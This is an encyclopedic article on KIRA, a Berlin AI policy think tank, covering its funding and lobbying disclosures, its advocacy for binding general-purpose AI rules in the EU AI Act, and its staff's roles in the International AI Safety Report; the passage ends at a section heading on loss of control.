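# KIRA, the Berlin think tank on AI risks and impacts

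## KIRA's founding, staff and money

KIRA is a small non-profit think tank in Berlin that works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI). Its name stands for *Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen* (centre for AI risks and impacts), and English texts mostly call it the "KIRA Center". Daniel Privitera founded and runs it. Since 2023 he and a few colleagues have argued for binding rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, proposed a state institute to study advanced AI for the German government, and estimated how much AI computing capacity Germany will need. Staff members have also taken personal roles in two international projects, the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

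In its current entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), KIRA describes itself as a think tank that studies the effects of advanced AI on society. The Lobbyregister is the public register in which organisations that seek to influence the German parliament (the Bundestag) or the federal government state their aims, staff and donors. KIRA says it wants to help policymakers and the general public understand modern AI, to foster dialogue between science, politics, business and civil society, and to promote a constructive debate about the technology's opportunities and risks. It does research and public relations work, connects people in the field and holds workshops. Its long-term aim is a future in which advanced AI systems are useful, safe and fair. Its policy demands, listed in the same entry, are much narrower. It wants legal duties for the providers of general-purpose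 AI, an AI security institute, and more computing capacity in Germany.

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks. Examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. KIRA's German texts call it *Allzweck-KI*. Narrow AI does one job, and KIRA's example in the register is a driver assistance system. Lawmakers can base rules for driver assistance on what might go wrong on the road. But a general-purpose model can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and the company that trains it cannot foresee every product customers will build with it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated by other companies into a variety of systems. In 2023 many people used "foundation model" to mean much the same thing, and neither term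 was familiar. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), an interview with Privitera, opens with a request that he explain both.

### Founding and legal form

That interview also suggests that KIRA existed by November 2023. Table.Media, a German publisher of political briefings, ran it on 24 November 2023 and introduced Privitera as KIRA's founder and executive director and as a PhD candidate at the University of Oxford. The page was updated on 28 May 2025, so an editor could have rewritten the introduction, but that seems unlikely. *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024) appeared on the same site eleven months after the interview. It has the same update date, which suggests a change across the whole site.

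KIRA thus existed by late November 2023, during the dispute over the AI Act that would occupy its first months. Negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission had broken off their talks because they disagreed about whether the law should cover foundation models and general-purpose AI. In December they agreed on a draft that included duties for providers, and KIRA urged the German government to vote for it. KIRA's first entry in the Lobbyregister, dated 2 January 2024, marks the start of its declared lobbying, not its founding. The entries for 2024 and 2025 give neither the date Privitera set up the company nor the source of its money in 2023.

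KIRA's full legal name ends in "gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)". An *Unternehmergesellschaft*, or UG, is a variant of the German limited company that a founder can set up with one euro of share capital, instead of the €25,000 an ordinary GmbH needs. A UG must put a quarter of each year's profit into a reserve, which it can use to build up its capital. *Haftungsbeschränkt* means "with limited liability". The small g stands for *gemeinnützig*, or charitable, which means the tax authorities recognise that the company serves the public benefit under the German tax code. It must spend its money on its charitable purpose and may not distribute profits to its owners. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

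A gUG is a cheap way for a founder with little money to start a charity. It also concentrates control, because it answers to its shareholders, whereas German charities are often associations whose members elect the board. Privitera is KIRA's managing director and the only person KIRA names as authorised to represent it. The register entry does not name the shareholders or mention a supervisory board.

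### Staff

*Daniel Privitera*, a profile by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, names Privitera as KIRA's founder and executive director and as lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. AIDAQ's speaker biography, also titled *Daniel Privitera*, adds that he was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice. Neither covers his career before KIRA, and the Table.Media introduction does not give the subject of his doctorate.

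Anton Leicht came to KIRA after working as a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag until December 2022, a post that KIRA discloses in the Lobbyregister. He holds a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, and in 2024 he was a doctoral candidate at the University of Bayreuth. MINT Research's *Anton Leicht* describes his subject as the democratic alignment of AI agents: who should have a say in the choices they make, how to aggregate those views, and which technical and political constraints apply. Tech Policy Press' *Anton Leicht*, a contributor's note from the same period, lists him as a policy specialist at KIRA.

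He has since become a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute. Its profile, *Anton Leicht*, places him in the technology and international affairs programme, where he studies the political economy of AI and the position of "middle powers", countries that matter in AI without leading it. *About*, the short biography on his own website, mentions the fellowship and his earlier work in German and EU politics but not KIRA. However, KIRA still named him in June 2026 as one of three people who lobby on its behalf. He may hold both positions, or he may have left KIRA and been kept on the list because the entry reports on 2025. Neither Carnegie nor KIRA gives a date for his arrival or departure.

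The third name is Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University in Berlin. Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox* describes him as working on AI policy at KIRA and as a co-author of the International AI Safety Report. KIRA's Lobbyregister entry of 18 December 2025, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), does not name him, but the version of 30 June 2026 does. He probably started earlier than those dates suggest, because KIRA reported 2.25 full-time equivalents in lobbying for 2025, which requires at least three people.

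Leicht and Fox's documented training is in philosophy, and Leicht also spent several years in politics. Their backgrounds suit KIRA's work, which consists of policy proposals and syntheses of other people's research. KIRA does not claim in its entry to test AI models itself.

### What KIRA reports to the lobby register

The Bundestag has kept the Lobbyregister since 2022. Organisations write their own entries, update them every year and can be fined up to €50,000 for false information. They report spending and donations in bands of €10,000. They must name a donor only if the gift exceeds €10,000 and makes up more than 10 per cent of all gifts that year.

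Registered organisations also list the legislative projects they try to influence, the written statements they send and the recipients. On 17 March 2025, for example, KIRA sent the Federal Chancellery and three ministries a three-page paper on an AI security institute, which is public in the Lobbyregister as *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504300001*. On 21 September 2025, it sent a 31-page study of computing capacity to members and groups of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and five ministries. The study was still missing from KIRA's entry on 18 December, almost three months later.

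The two versions of the entry yield the following figures, all of them KIRA's own.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents in lobbying | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Spending on lobbying | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Total donations | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
| Joel Richard | €40,001–50,000 | not named |
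| Mercator Stiftung | not named | €10,001–20,000 |
| Public grants above €10,000 | none | none |
| Membership fees | €0 | €0 |
| Main sources of income | donations, economic activity | donations |

The staffing figure counts only working time spent lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government. It can leave out researchers who deal with neither, as well as the hours lobbyists spend on other work, so KIRA's total headcount cannot be worked out from the entry. The spending figure likewise covers only lobbying, not KIRA's total spending.

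With that caution, KIRA's spending on lobbying rose by a factor of between 2.2 and 3 from 2024 to 2025, while donations rose by 13 to 29 per cent. Lobbying spending was equal to roughly a third of donations in 2024 and 61 to 71 per cent in 2025. The entry contains no explanation for the change. KIRA may have hired people to lobby, moved staff over from research, or drawn the line between research and lobbying differently.

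KIRA received at most €330,000 in donations in 2024 and 2025 together, which is modest by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, once recommended a single grant of €390,528 to another Berlin think tank, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, for reports on the movement of AI talent and the microchip supply chain.

For 2024 KIRA also listed "economic activity" as its second main source of income, after donations. For a charity, this means earnings from goods or services, such as a paid study or workshop. The entry doesn't give the amount, the customer or the service provided. KIRA attached its 2024 annual accounts as a separate file, and as of June 2026 it had attached none for 2025. It also declares that it lobbies only in its own interest and not for clients, which doesn't rule out other paid work.

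### The donors

The bands allow only a range for the GTR Foundation's share of donations. For 2024, the minimum is the bottom of the foundation's band divided by the top of the band for all donations (30,001 / 150,000, or 20 per cent), and the maximum is the top of the foundation's band divided by the bottom of the band for all donations (40,000 / 140,001, or 29 per cent). The same calculation for 2025 gives 61 to 71 per cent. The foundation ranked third among the named donors in 2024 and gave most of KIRA's donations in 2025.

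KIRA's growth in donations in 2025 came entirely from the GTR Foundation, which gave €70,000 to €90,000 more than in 2024. Donations from all other sources fell from between €100,000 and €120,000 to between €50,000 and €70,000. Wiesemann, the largest donor of 2024, reduced his gift by at least €10,000. Richard either gave nothing in 2025 or gave less than the disclosure threshold.

KIRA identifies its main donor only as GTR, which very probably means the Global Technology Risk Foundation. AISafety.com's directory *Funding* (2026) describes this as the Berlin foundation of the technology investor Jan Beckers. The abbreviation, city and subject all fit, but neither the directory nor KIRA's entry confirms the match. According to the directory, the foundation funds audits and evaluations of large language models (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), interpretability (research into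 a model's internal workings) and global AI governance. KIRA would come under governance. The directory lists funders of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, so if the match is right, KIRA's main donor has a declared interest in the risks KIRA studies.

Beckers made his money in internet companies. Founders Pledge's *Jan Beckers* describes him as co-founder of the IONIQ Group (formerly HitFox), an early investor in the food delivery company Delivery Hero, and chief investment officer of BIT Capital, where he is responsible for funds that invest in internet companies. He also follows the chip industry closely. BIT Capital's *Why TSMC promises more than Nvidia* (2025) summarises an article in the newspaper F.A.Z. in which he explained what he no longer liked about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

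An investor of this kind has a commercial interest in AI policy, but that interest only partly matches KIRA's programme. More German data centres would bring chip makers more orders, while binding duties for the providers of AI models would impose costs on some of the technology companies in which such funds invest. Neither the directory nor KIRA's entry connects Beckers with any particular proposal. Both he and Privitera have profile pages at Founders Pledge, but Privitera's page does not explain his relation to the organisation, and the two profiles are not evidence that it arranged the gift.

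The register lists only names and gift amounts for Wiesemann and Richard. KIRA does not give a profession or place of residence for either man, so readers cannot tell from the entry what else they support.

The name "Mercator Stiftung" is also ambiguous, because Stiftung Mercator in Germany and a separate Swiss foundation both use it, and KIRA does not specify which one it means. The disclosure rule required KIRA to name the foundation only because its gift exceeded 10 per cent of a total of at least €170,001, so the gift was larger than €17,000. If it came from the German foundation, KIRA has received money from a second kind of AI philanthropy. European AI & Society Fund's *Over €5 million raised to ensure AI benefits everyone* lists Stiftung Mercator among the fund's contributors, alongside the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Robert Bosch Stiftung. That fund pays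 for work on human rights, workers' rights, climate change and the enforcement of European law, and its grantees tend to approach AI from these concerns. The GTR Foundation's directory entry, by contrast, is all about understanding and governing AI models.

None of the largest AI safety funders appears among KIRA's named donors. The *Funding* directory describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of work to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another well-known funder in the field. Any gift above €15,000 in 2024 or €18,000 in 2025 would have exceeded 10 per cent of KIRA's total, even at the top of the band, and KIRA would have had to name the donor. A typical institutional grant is many times larger, so KIRA would have had to disclose one in either year. These funders could still have supported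 KIRA through a grant in 2023 or 2026, through payment for a service, which would count as economic activity, or through another foundation. KIRA names the GTR Foundation as the donor but does not say where the foundation's own money comes from.

Subtracting the named gifts leaves at most €30,000 that could have come from donors below the threshold in 2024, and at most €22,000 in 2025.

### Dependence on one donor

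Colleagues and publishers, including Tech Policy Press and Founders Pledge, commonly describe KIRA as independent. The register supports this in several respects. KIRA reports no public grants above €10,000, has no paying members to represent, and accepts no lobbying assignments. The named donors include no AI company, and the unnamed donors gave too little to sustain an organisation of this size.

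In 2025, however, KIRA depended financially on a single donor, the GTR Foundation. Without the foundation, KIRA would have received €50,000 to €70,000 in donations, roughly half of what it spent on lobbying alone. Unless it had reserves or found a replacement, it would have had to cut staff or hours. A donor in that position can have influence without giving instructions, because the recipient can work out which projects would put next year's gift at risk.

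The order of events is evidence against a strong version of the suspicion that the foundation's money shaped KIRA's positions. Privitera argued for strict rules on the strongest AI models in November 2023. In October 2024, Privitera and Leicht wrote about the need to pool the German state's AI expertise. That year the foundation provided less than 30 per cent of donations, and two private individuals each gave more. Both positions therefore predate the foundation's becoming the dominant donor. The more ordinary explanation is that a foundation that cares about AI risk looks for a think tank already working on it. However, the donors of 2023 are unknown, and the evidence is weaker for the study of computing capacity, which KIRA submitted in September 2025, the year in which the foundation paid for most of KIRA's work.

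KIRA labels each of the named gifts as a donation to fulfil the company's charitable purpose. The phrase suggests general support rather than money for a specific project, but it is standard wording. The register entry does not include the grant agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GTR Foundation attached conditions, promised money for more than one year or takes part in KIRA's decisions. KIRA's figures for 2026, due in the register in 2027, will show whether the foundation still provides most of the donations.

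## The case for binding rules on general-purpose AI in the AI Act, 2023–2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and modelled it on the EU's product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer declares a product's intended purpose, and the manufacturer's duties depend on what could go wrong in that use. The Commission applied the same idea to AI. It proposed to ban a few uses, put others, such as sorting job applications, in a high-risk class with strict duties, and leave most of the rest alone.

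A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so lawmakers could not apply the method to it. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares such models to plasticine and concludes that they fell outside the draft. If a software company had bought access to a language model and built a program that ranks job applicants, the 2021 draft would have required the company to manage the risks, check the data and document the system. The model's developer would have had no comparable duty, although only the developer knew what was in the training data and could retrain the model.

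KIRA states in the Lobbyregister that the Act originally dealt only with narrow AI, though the draft could still cover a general-purpose model once somebody built it into a high-risk product. The Mozilla Foundation and researchers from several other institutions argued more narrowly, in a policy brief with 57 further signatories, that the draft effectively exempted the models' original developers from several requirements.

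In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to close this gap with a new Article 28b, which put duties directly on the providers of foundation models. *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, by Leicht and Dominik Hermle (2023), gives examples of what the article might have required. Providers might have had to screen a model for resistance to misuse before publishing it, or pay for harm caused by blatant security gaps.

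### The talks break down

Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of most EU laws in closed negotiations called the trilogue. By autumn 2023, Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, favoured a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Jascha Bareis describes the plan in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog. Providers would have had to let testers attack these models before release and submit to outside audits afterwards. Spain had also drafted duties for providers that license a general-purpose system to companies for risky uses. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), these providers would have had to name possible high-risk uses and give customers the information needed to comply with the Act.

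On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, a technical committee, representatives of member states objected to any regulation of foundation models. Taylor Wessing calls this an unexpected setback, since the talks had been making progress. It was serious because the negotiators had planned to finish by 6 December and European elections were due in June 2024. Without a deal before the elections, a new Parliament and Commission would have had to take up the law.

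### What KIRA asked for

KIRA wanted the AI Act to impose binding rules on general-purpose AI, such as transparency and evaluation duties. It wanted providers to be responsible for compliance, "instead of merely their users", as it wrote in the Lobbyregister. In the Commission's draft, "user" mainly meant a company or authority that deployed an AI system, not a private person using a chatbot. KIRA's demand therefore concerned how to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the businesses that rely on it.

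In his interview of 24 November, Privitera argued for a narrow scope, which Table.Media summarised in the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". According to Table.Media's introduction, his other main argument was that Europe would harm itself by letting developers in the United States write their own rules. American companies made most of the strongest models, and under self-regulation they would largely have decided for themselves how carefully to test them. European businesses that built on those models would have had to accept the result.

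Leicht and Hermle made the economic argument in more detail in an article whose reprint is dated 23 November, one day before the interview. Leicht signed it as a doctoral student, not for KIRA, so it does not state KIRA's position. Leicht and Hermle argued that Europe would most likely not produce globally competitive providers of foundation models, and that its AI companies would mostly adapt and deploy models made elsewhere. Rules for the providers would then fall mainly on foreign companies and spare European ones much of the work. If lawmakers regulated only the finished applications, thousands of European firms would each have to check a model they had not built.

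The argument depends on a forecast that European companies will not catch up with their American rivals. A European company that did would face the same duties with less money and fewer lawyers. Limiting the strict rules to the strongest models reduces this problem, because a company would face them only once it had built such a model.

### The case for self-regulation

Germany, France and Italy took the opposite position in a joint paper that reached the press around 19 November. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Large and small providers could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would also have to define model cards, which give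 information about a model. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Table.Media described the codes as a solution for an interim period, so the three governments had not ruled out stricter rules later.

The governments' main reason was that the risk lies in the application, not the technology. The same model can summarise a novel or reject a job applicant, and only the second use can deprive someone of a job. A law on recruitment software addresses that harm whichever model the software uses. The governments also warned against "un-tested norms". In 2023 regulators had little experience of evaluating large models, and amending an EU law takes years, whereas companies can revise a code of conduct as the methods improve.

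Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, backed the paper on 23 November. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president Ralf Wintergerst said that the EU's data protection law still caused legal uncertainty after five years. He argued that a provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of every application that others build on its model, and feared that strict rules would drive companies and experts abroad. The main industry federations of Germany and France, BDI and MEDEF, had already written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation, as Table.Media reported on 17 November.

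The governments also had domestic companies to protect. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France were developing foundation models, and Verfassungsblog author Bareis attributes the joint paper to pressure from them. Such pressure would not in itself make the governments' point about applications wrong.

Two legal scholars answered these arguments at a press briefing on 7 December, during the final talks. Science Media Center Germany (2023) published the transcript in *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick*. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute found it odd to argue that a provider cannot foresee the risks because a model has so many uses. If the uses are too many to assess, she said, the technology is high-risk by definition. She compared the model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and said it makes little sense to force every household to install a filter and leave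 the spring alone. She wanted duties for both foundation models and the applications built on them, since a fault in a model can spread to every application that uses it.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, objected that a company can leave a voluntary code when it tires of it, and gave Elon Musk's Twitter as the example. He also thought even Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford to comply with Parliament's proposal, because the rules mostly required what careful developers did anyway. Citing a study by the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, he put the cost of developing a top model at around €60 million and the cost of compliance at about 1 per cent of that, or some €600,000.

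Hacker's figures weaken the claim that regulation would crush European developers, but they do not address the concern about untested norms, since a duty can be inexpensive to meet and still be badly designed. The negotiators accepted part of this concern. They wrote the duties into law but left much of the detail to codes of practice.

### Two levels of duties

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023. Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

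Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can come from the most capable models, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Besides the duties above, providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against attack. The evaluation must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies, and independent experts later drafted one that spelled out the duties.

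The German government claimed the result as largely its own. Franziska Brantner, a Green politician and parliamentary state secretary in the economics ministry, told the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law. According to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023), she said the government had only wanted providers of smaller models to meet their duties through codes of practice, and that the deal allowed this. This is a generous reading of a paper in which three governments had opposed statutory rules for foundation models. Hacker's description is closer to the documents. He had told journalists on 7 December that, if the expected compromise held, the three countries' fundamental opposition to binding rules would have failed.

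The outcome was close to what KIRA had asked for. The transparency duties apply to all providers, and the evaluation duties only to those with the strongest models. But Parliament and Spain had already proposed such tiers before the talks broke down on 9 November, and the industry federations were writing letters against them a week before Privitera's interview appeared. He was therefore defending an existing proposal that was in danger.

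Some experts thought the lower level was too weak. At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, Hacker argued that models below the top rank could also help people write malware or plan attacks with biological or chemical weapons. He wanted all providers to take measures on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety. This would have imposed strict rules on many more companies than Privitera had in mind.

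### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act sets special duties for the strongest models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the threshold applies to the total used in training, not to the speed of the computer.

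Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a rule of thumb for the usual kind of language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which the model learns. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

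Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

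Spain had first proposed a threshold of 10^26, which neither model would have reached. Hacker preferred 10^24, which would have covered both. He feared that the Spanish figure would exclude even GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

Critics of the threshold object that compute does not measure danger. Wintergerst had said for Bitkom in November that a model's size was no measure of its risk. On 13 December, Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat on the digital committee, raised the related problem that developers were moving towards smaller models. Better data and training methods can make a model more capable without more compute, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A widely used model below the threshold may also do more harm than a larger one that hardly anyone uses. Marvi suggested classifying models by how much people use them.

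According to the Bundestag minutes, Brantner replied that FLOP would not be the only criterion. User numbers could also count, and the threshold could change as the technology developed. In line with her reply, the final text allows the Commission to place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the upper class because of its capabilities, its number of users or other criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks.

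Starting with compute is also practical, because a provider knows the figure early and an authority can check it against records. Capability tests come later, and experts disagree about which ones to trust. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal, discusses this uncertainty about benchmarks. But the reply works better for models above the compute threshold, where the provider has to notify the Commission and make the case for an exception. The Commission may have to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, which takes staff and technical knowledge.

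### How Germany came to vote yes

After the December deal, the member states still had to approve the text. Their ambassadors in Brussels, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), were to vote on 2 February 2024. Approval required at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the population, so with any fourth state they could have blocked the law. An abstention has the same effect as a no, and German governments usually abstain when the coalition partners cannot agree, so one minister in Berlin who held out against the Act could put it at risk.

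That minister, Volker Wissing, was in charge of digital affairs and belonged to the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party in coalition with the Social Democrats and the Greens. An opposition member told Brantner in committee that Wissing had said before the final talks that a failure of the AI Act would be less dramatic than a bad law. Brantner agreed that a good result mattered more than a quick one, but said the government was leaning towards a positive view and had expected worse. Thomas Jarzombek of the opposition Christian Democrats called the deal the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed biometric surveillance and buried foundation models in bureaucracy. Table.Media reported that by 12 January FDP members of the European Parliament had rejected the compromise and it was unclear how Germany would vote.

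KIRA urged the government to approve the text, and many others also wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. In a letter of 28 November, quoted in Bareis's commentary, AI experts had told the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure". Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation, according to Table.Media. Writers and translators protested through Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 associations with 16,500 members. Its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung* expressed dismay at Germany's new position to Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Wissing and the economics minister Robert Habeck.

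Industry was less united by January. The German AI Association (2023) had followed the dispute over foundation models closely and welcomed efforts to reconcile the two sides. On 26 January, the association, writing under its German name, KI Bundesverband (2024), said it still disliked parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI. But it warned that failure to pass the Act might do more damage, because the elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave ordinary businesses uncertain for months about how to introduce AI products. The argument was useful to supporters of the law because it came from companies that Wissing wanted to protect.

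Wissing gave way on 30 January. Table.Media reported that the economics and justice ministries, which led on the Act, had announced that Germany would vote yes. In Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act*, he called the result an "acceptable compromise" and claimed improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, without giving details. He is unlikely to have won much in the text during those last days, since the moderator from Science Media Center Germany (2024) said at a second briefing, on 25 January, that the probably final version had leaked that Monday. How Germany would apply the law remained open, and Wissing told Bloomberg (2024) that the government would use all the room it had to avoid double regulation.

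Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that his party had also dropped its objections. Bitkom (2024), which in November had called tiered rules a wrong turn, now said German approval could give companies the legal certainty they urgently needed. Marvi and Zorn (2024), the Social Democrats' two spokesmen on the law, expressed relief in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act*.

On 2 February the ambassadors approved the Act unanimously. *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* (Bertuzzi, 2024) attributes Germany's decision to back it to Wissing's isolation among his coalition partners. Germany's decision tipped the balance against France, which had resisted parts of the deal until the last days. The European Parliament approved the Act in March, and it entered into force in August 2024.

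No known source credits KIRA with the German vote, and KIRA does not claim credit. It reports what it asked the government to do but doesn't say whether anyone there listened. It declared the AI Act as a lobbying project only on 11 April 2024, more than two months after the vote, and lists no written statement under it. Organisations have had to upload such statements only since March 2024, so KIRA may have written to ministries or met officials earlier without any public record. The economics ministry hardly needed persuading, since Brantner had spoken well of the deal five days after the negotiators reached it. Wissing was the one who had to change his mind, and nothing in the register shows that KIRA ever spoke to him.

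## KIRA's part in the International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. An interim version appeared in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Privitera was lead writer of the interim version and the first full report, and Fox co-wrote both full reports. They took part as individuals, and KIRA appears in the lists of contributors only as their employer.

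### How the report comes about

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila is an AI research institute in Quebec founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern machine learning. Like the IPCC, the report's writers summarise existing research and recommend no policies. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they have no such power over this report. In *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the British government for agreeing to give the writers complete independence. Britain pays for much of the report's administration, however, and its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, runs the secretariat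 with Mila.

Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the first full report, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member. Germany chose Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), so KIRA's staff never represented the German government. The panel comments on the text but does not write it. Privitera, the scientific lead Sören Mindermann and 28 other writers, including Fox, wrote the report. Most of them came from universities and research institutes. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reviewed the draft, as did civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

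According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early drafts of the latest edition. The team then assembles a single draft for the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

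A lead writer guides the writing team under the chair and helps decide which objections to accept. In 2024 and 2025 Privitera was the only lead writer, and dozens of specialists contributed to a text of nearly 300 pages. The post gave him more say over structure and wording than the other writers had. But Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility, and each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so readers cannot attribute a particular finding to Privitera, Fox or KIRA.

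KIRA's people also worked on the 2026 edition, but Privitera no longer led the writing.

| Publication | Privitera | Fox | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | lead writer | not listed | not listed |
| First full report, January 2025 | lead writer | writing group | not listed |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "Interim Lead 2026" | writing group | not listed |
| Second full report, February 2026 | special adviser to the chair, then consultant | core writer | informal reviewer |

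Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria were lead writers in 2026. Privitera advised Bengio during the planning phase from February to July 2025 and was then a consultant to the team. His title in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement on safeguards, suggests that he and Mindermann ran the preparations until the new lead writers took over. Fox was one of four core writers. The 2026 edition names Leicht without an affiliation, so his comments do not count as a contribution by KIRA.

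The United States nominated an official from its commerce department for the interim version and the first full report, but it is not on the list of 29 countries in the 2026 edition.

### The risks as the writers saw them in January 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The evidence is strongest for harms that were already happening, such as fraud, bias and false answers, and weaker for those that depended on further progress.

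Malicious use means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Criminals use AI to make pornographic images of real people, imitate voices for fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. The International AI Safety Report found many accounts of such incidents but no reliable statistics on how often they occur. It also reported that AI systems could carry out cyberattack tasks of low and medium complexity, and that one system, with human help, had discovered an unknown vulnerability in widely used software.

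When researchers tested how well an AI system could plan the production of biological weapons, it sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. One company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Turning a plan into a weapon still takes substantial resources and expertise, and governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. A chatbot may give false medical or legal advice, and users often do not know its limits. Bias is another example. Several studies had found that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English. The report also lists loss of control in this category, although it was hypothetical at the time.

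Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. One study estimated that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones, but "affect" includes making workers more productive. The measured effects were smaller. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, an online labour market had 2 per cent fewer advertisements for writing jobs, and writers' monthly earnings there had fallen by 5.2 per cent. Customer service agents who used AI became 14 per cent more productive. The report also warned that if many banks and hospitals rely on the same few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once.

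"Systemic risk" means something different in the report than in the AI Act. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon would fall under malicious use in the report and systemic risk in the Act.

Krüger called the report a good, comprehensive stocktaking in a DFKI press release on idw, a German science news service. He saw the greatest danger in faulty AI that becomes part of everyday life and gradually influences society. A scholarly response, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), found the conclusions informative but objected that reliability and safety are different, a distinction that comes from engineering. A machine can do exactly what its designers specified, every time, and still injure someone because they overlooked a hazard. Better models would not remove that danger, which depends on how people use a system and who checks it.

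### How the writers handled disagreement about loss of control

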